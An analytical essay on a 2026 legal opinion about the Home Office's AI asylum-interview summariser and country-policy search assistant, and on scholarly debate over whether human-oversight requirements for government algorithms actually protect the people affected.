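British public law places a more demanding duty on the person who decides. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026) is a legal opinion, not a court ruling, on the Home Office's interview summariser and country-policy search assistant. The campaign group Open Rights Group commissioned it from the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson, and published it in March, a month before the summariser's national launch.

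The barristers argue mainly that both tools "create new text" instead of indexing the existing evidence. Asylum caseworkers must consider every relevant fact, and a generated summary may omit some. The barristers suggest that a tool could instead label the transcript, for example by listing the paragraphs in which an applicant describes being tortured, so that the caseworker reads the applicant's own words.

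An index would largely prevent fabrications and distortions, but not omissions. If it failed to list a fourth paragraph about torture, a caseworker who relied on it would miss that paragraph as easily as with a summary. An index would still be safer than a summary, because the caseworker would have to open the transcript to learn anything.

The Home Office says the tools only assist. In its published evaluation, it said they "do not, and cannot replace any part of the decision-making process". It gave a similar reason for not telling applicants about the summariser, saying that it is an additional aid and that caseworkers must still review the full transcript.

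The barristers agree that the tools legally cannot replace part of the process, but suspect that they do in practice. They find it hard to see how the tools would save time if caseworkers had to read everything carefully to confirm each summary. This suspicion is reasonable but unproven, because the time saved in the pilot could have come from less rereading.

The barristers accept that "no issue would arise" if a caseworker used the summary as an aid but properly considered all the source material, and they saw no sign that caseworkers had handed their decisions over to the AI. But if a caseworker relied on a summary that left out relevant evidence, a court could find that the caseworker had failed to consider that evidence. In the barristers' view, it is not enough for the AI to have taken it into account.

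The opinion also sets out duties for the Home Office itself, which a caseworker could not carry out from one file. Under the Tameside duty, a public body must make reasonable inquiries before it acts. The barristers argue that the Home Office should find out how often the tools make errors, whether they worsen decisions or discriminate, and whether alternatives would work as well, and then keep monitoring the tools.

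Their firmest conclusion is that applicants have a right to know that AI is being used and to see the summary, and that failing to tell them is "likely to be unlawful". Most of the opinion's other conclusions describe risks that depend on how caseworkers use the tools and what safeguards exist. Alsherif and Deen (2026) therefore go too far in *AI in Asylum Decisions* when they say the opinion found the tools themselves likely unlawful.

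The opinion also has a factual weakness. The barristers assumed that the search assistant, like the summariser, gives no source references, but according to the Home Office's evaluation, it does. Their criticism on this point therefore applies only to the summariser.

Accounts also differ on what caseworkers have to do. The barristers found no clear guidance telling caseworkers to consider all the source material, but the minister, Alex Norris, later told Parliament that they must read all the evidence. Alsherif and Deen wrote in June that caseworkers don't have to verify the AI's output against the source. All three accounts could be accurate, because caseworkers can read a transcript without checking the summary against it. For example, a caseworker could read all 50 pages and still remember the summary's version of a disputed date.

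### Do oversight rules make bad systems look safe?

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for some form of human oversight. He argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, as research on automation bias suggests. He also argues that the policies make the problem worse by giving governments a reason to adopt faulty or controversial systems, and that they let agencies and vendors blame the human reviewer if something goes wrong.

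Green proposes shifting the burden from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review that justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

During the asylum summariser's pilot, specialists withheld faulty summaries from caseworkers. Before the launch, the Home Office would have had to show that caseworkers could catch errors like these themselves. Alsherif and Deen ask for something similar to Green's public review. They want the Home Office to suspend the tools, publish its assessments and consult civil society before any future use.

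*Humans in the Loop* (2023), by Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, describes roles for a reviewer besides catching errors, such as treating the affected person with dignity and taking responsibility for the outcome. An asylum seeker may reasonably want a person to decide the claim even if that person is no more accurate than a machine. But a government that presents its caseworkers as the safeguard against bad summaries still needs them to catch errors.

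Johann Laux accepts much of the criticism but would keep the overseers and build checks on them into the system. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he models these checks on the limits democracies place on officials' power, such as fixed terms, collective decisions and transparency. This is compatible with Green's remedy, since an agency could include such checks in its evidence.

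Reviewers' abilities also depend on the system's design. Source links, for example, helped readers of medical notes answer far more questions correctly. This finding weakens any claim that people can't oversee AI, but it supports Green's demand for evidence, because an agency can't know whether its own design helps without testing it.

Green's approach also has drawbacks. Public approval could take months for each tool, and an agency might have to repeat it whenever the model changed. Officials and the public could approve a weak justification. A sensible compromise would require the full process for asylum and benefit decisions, and only a published test for tools that do less harm when they fail.

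A duty on the human reviewer also gives people a way to challenge a decision. The barristers' argument about missing evidence works only because the law requires the caseworker to consider the evidence personally. If the law required only that the Home Office test its summariser and get it approved, an applicant whose summary left out a key fact might have a weaker case.
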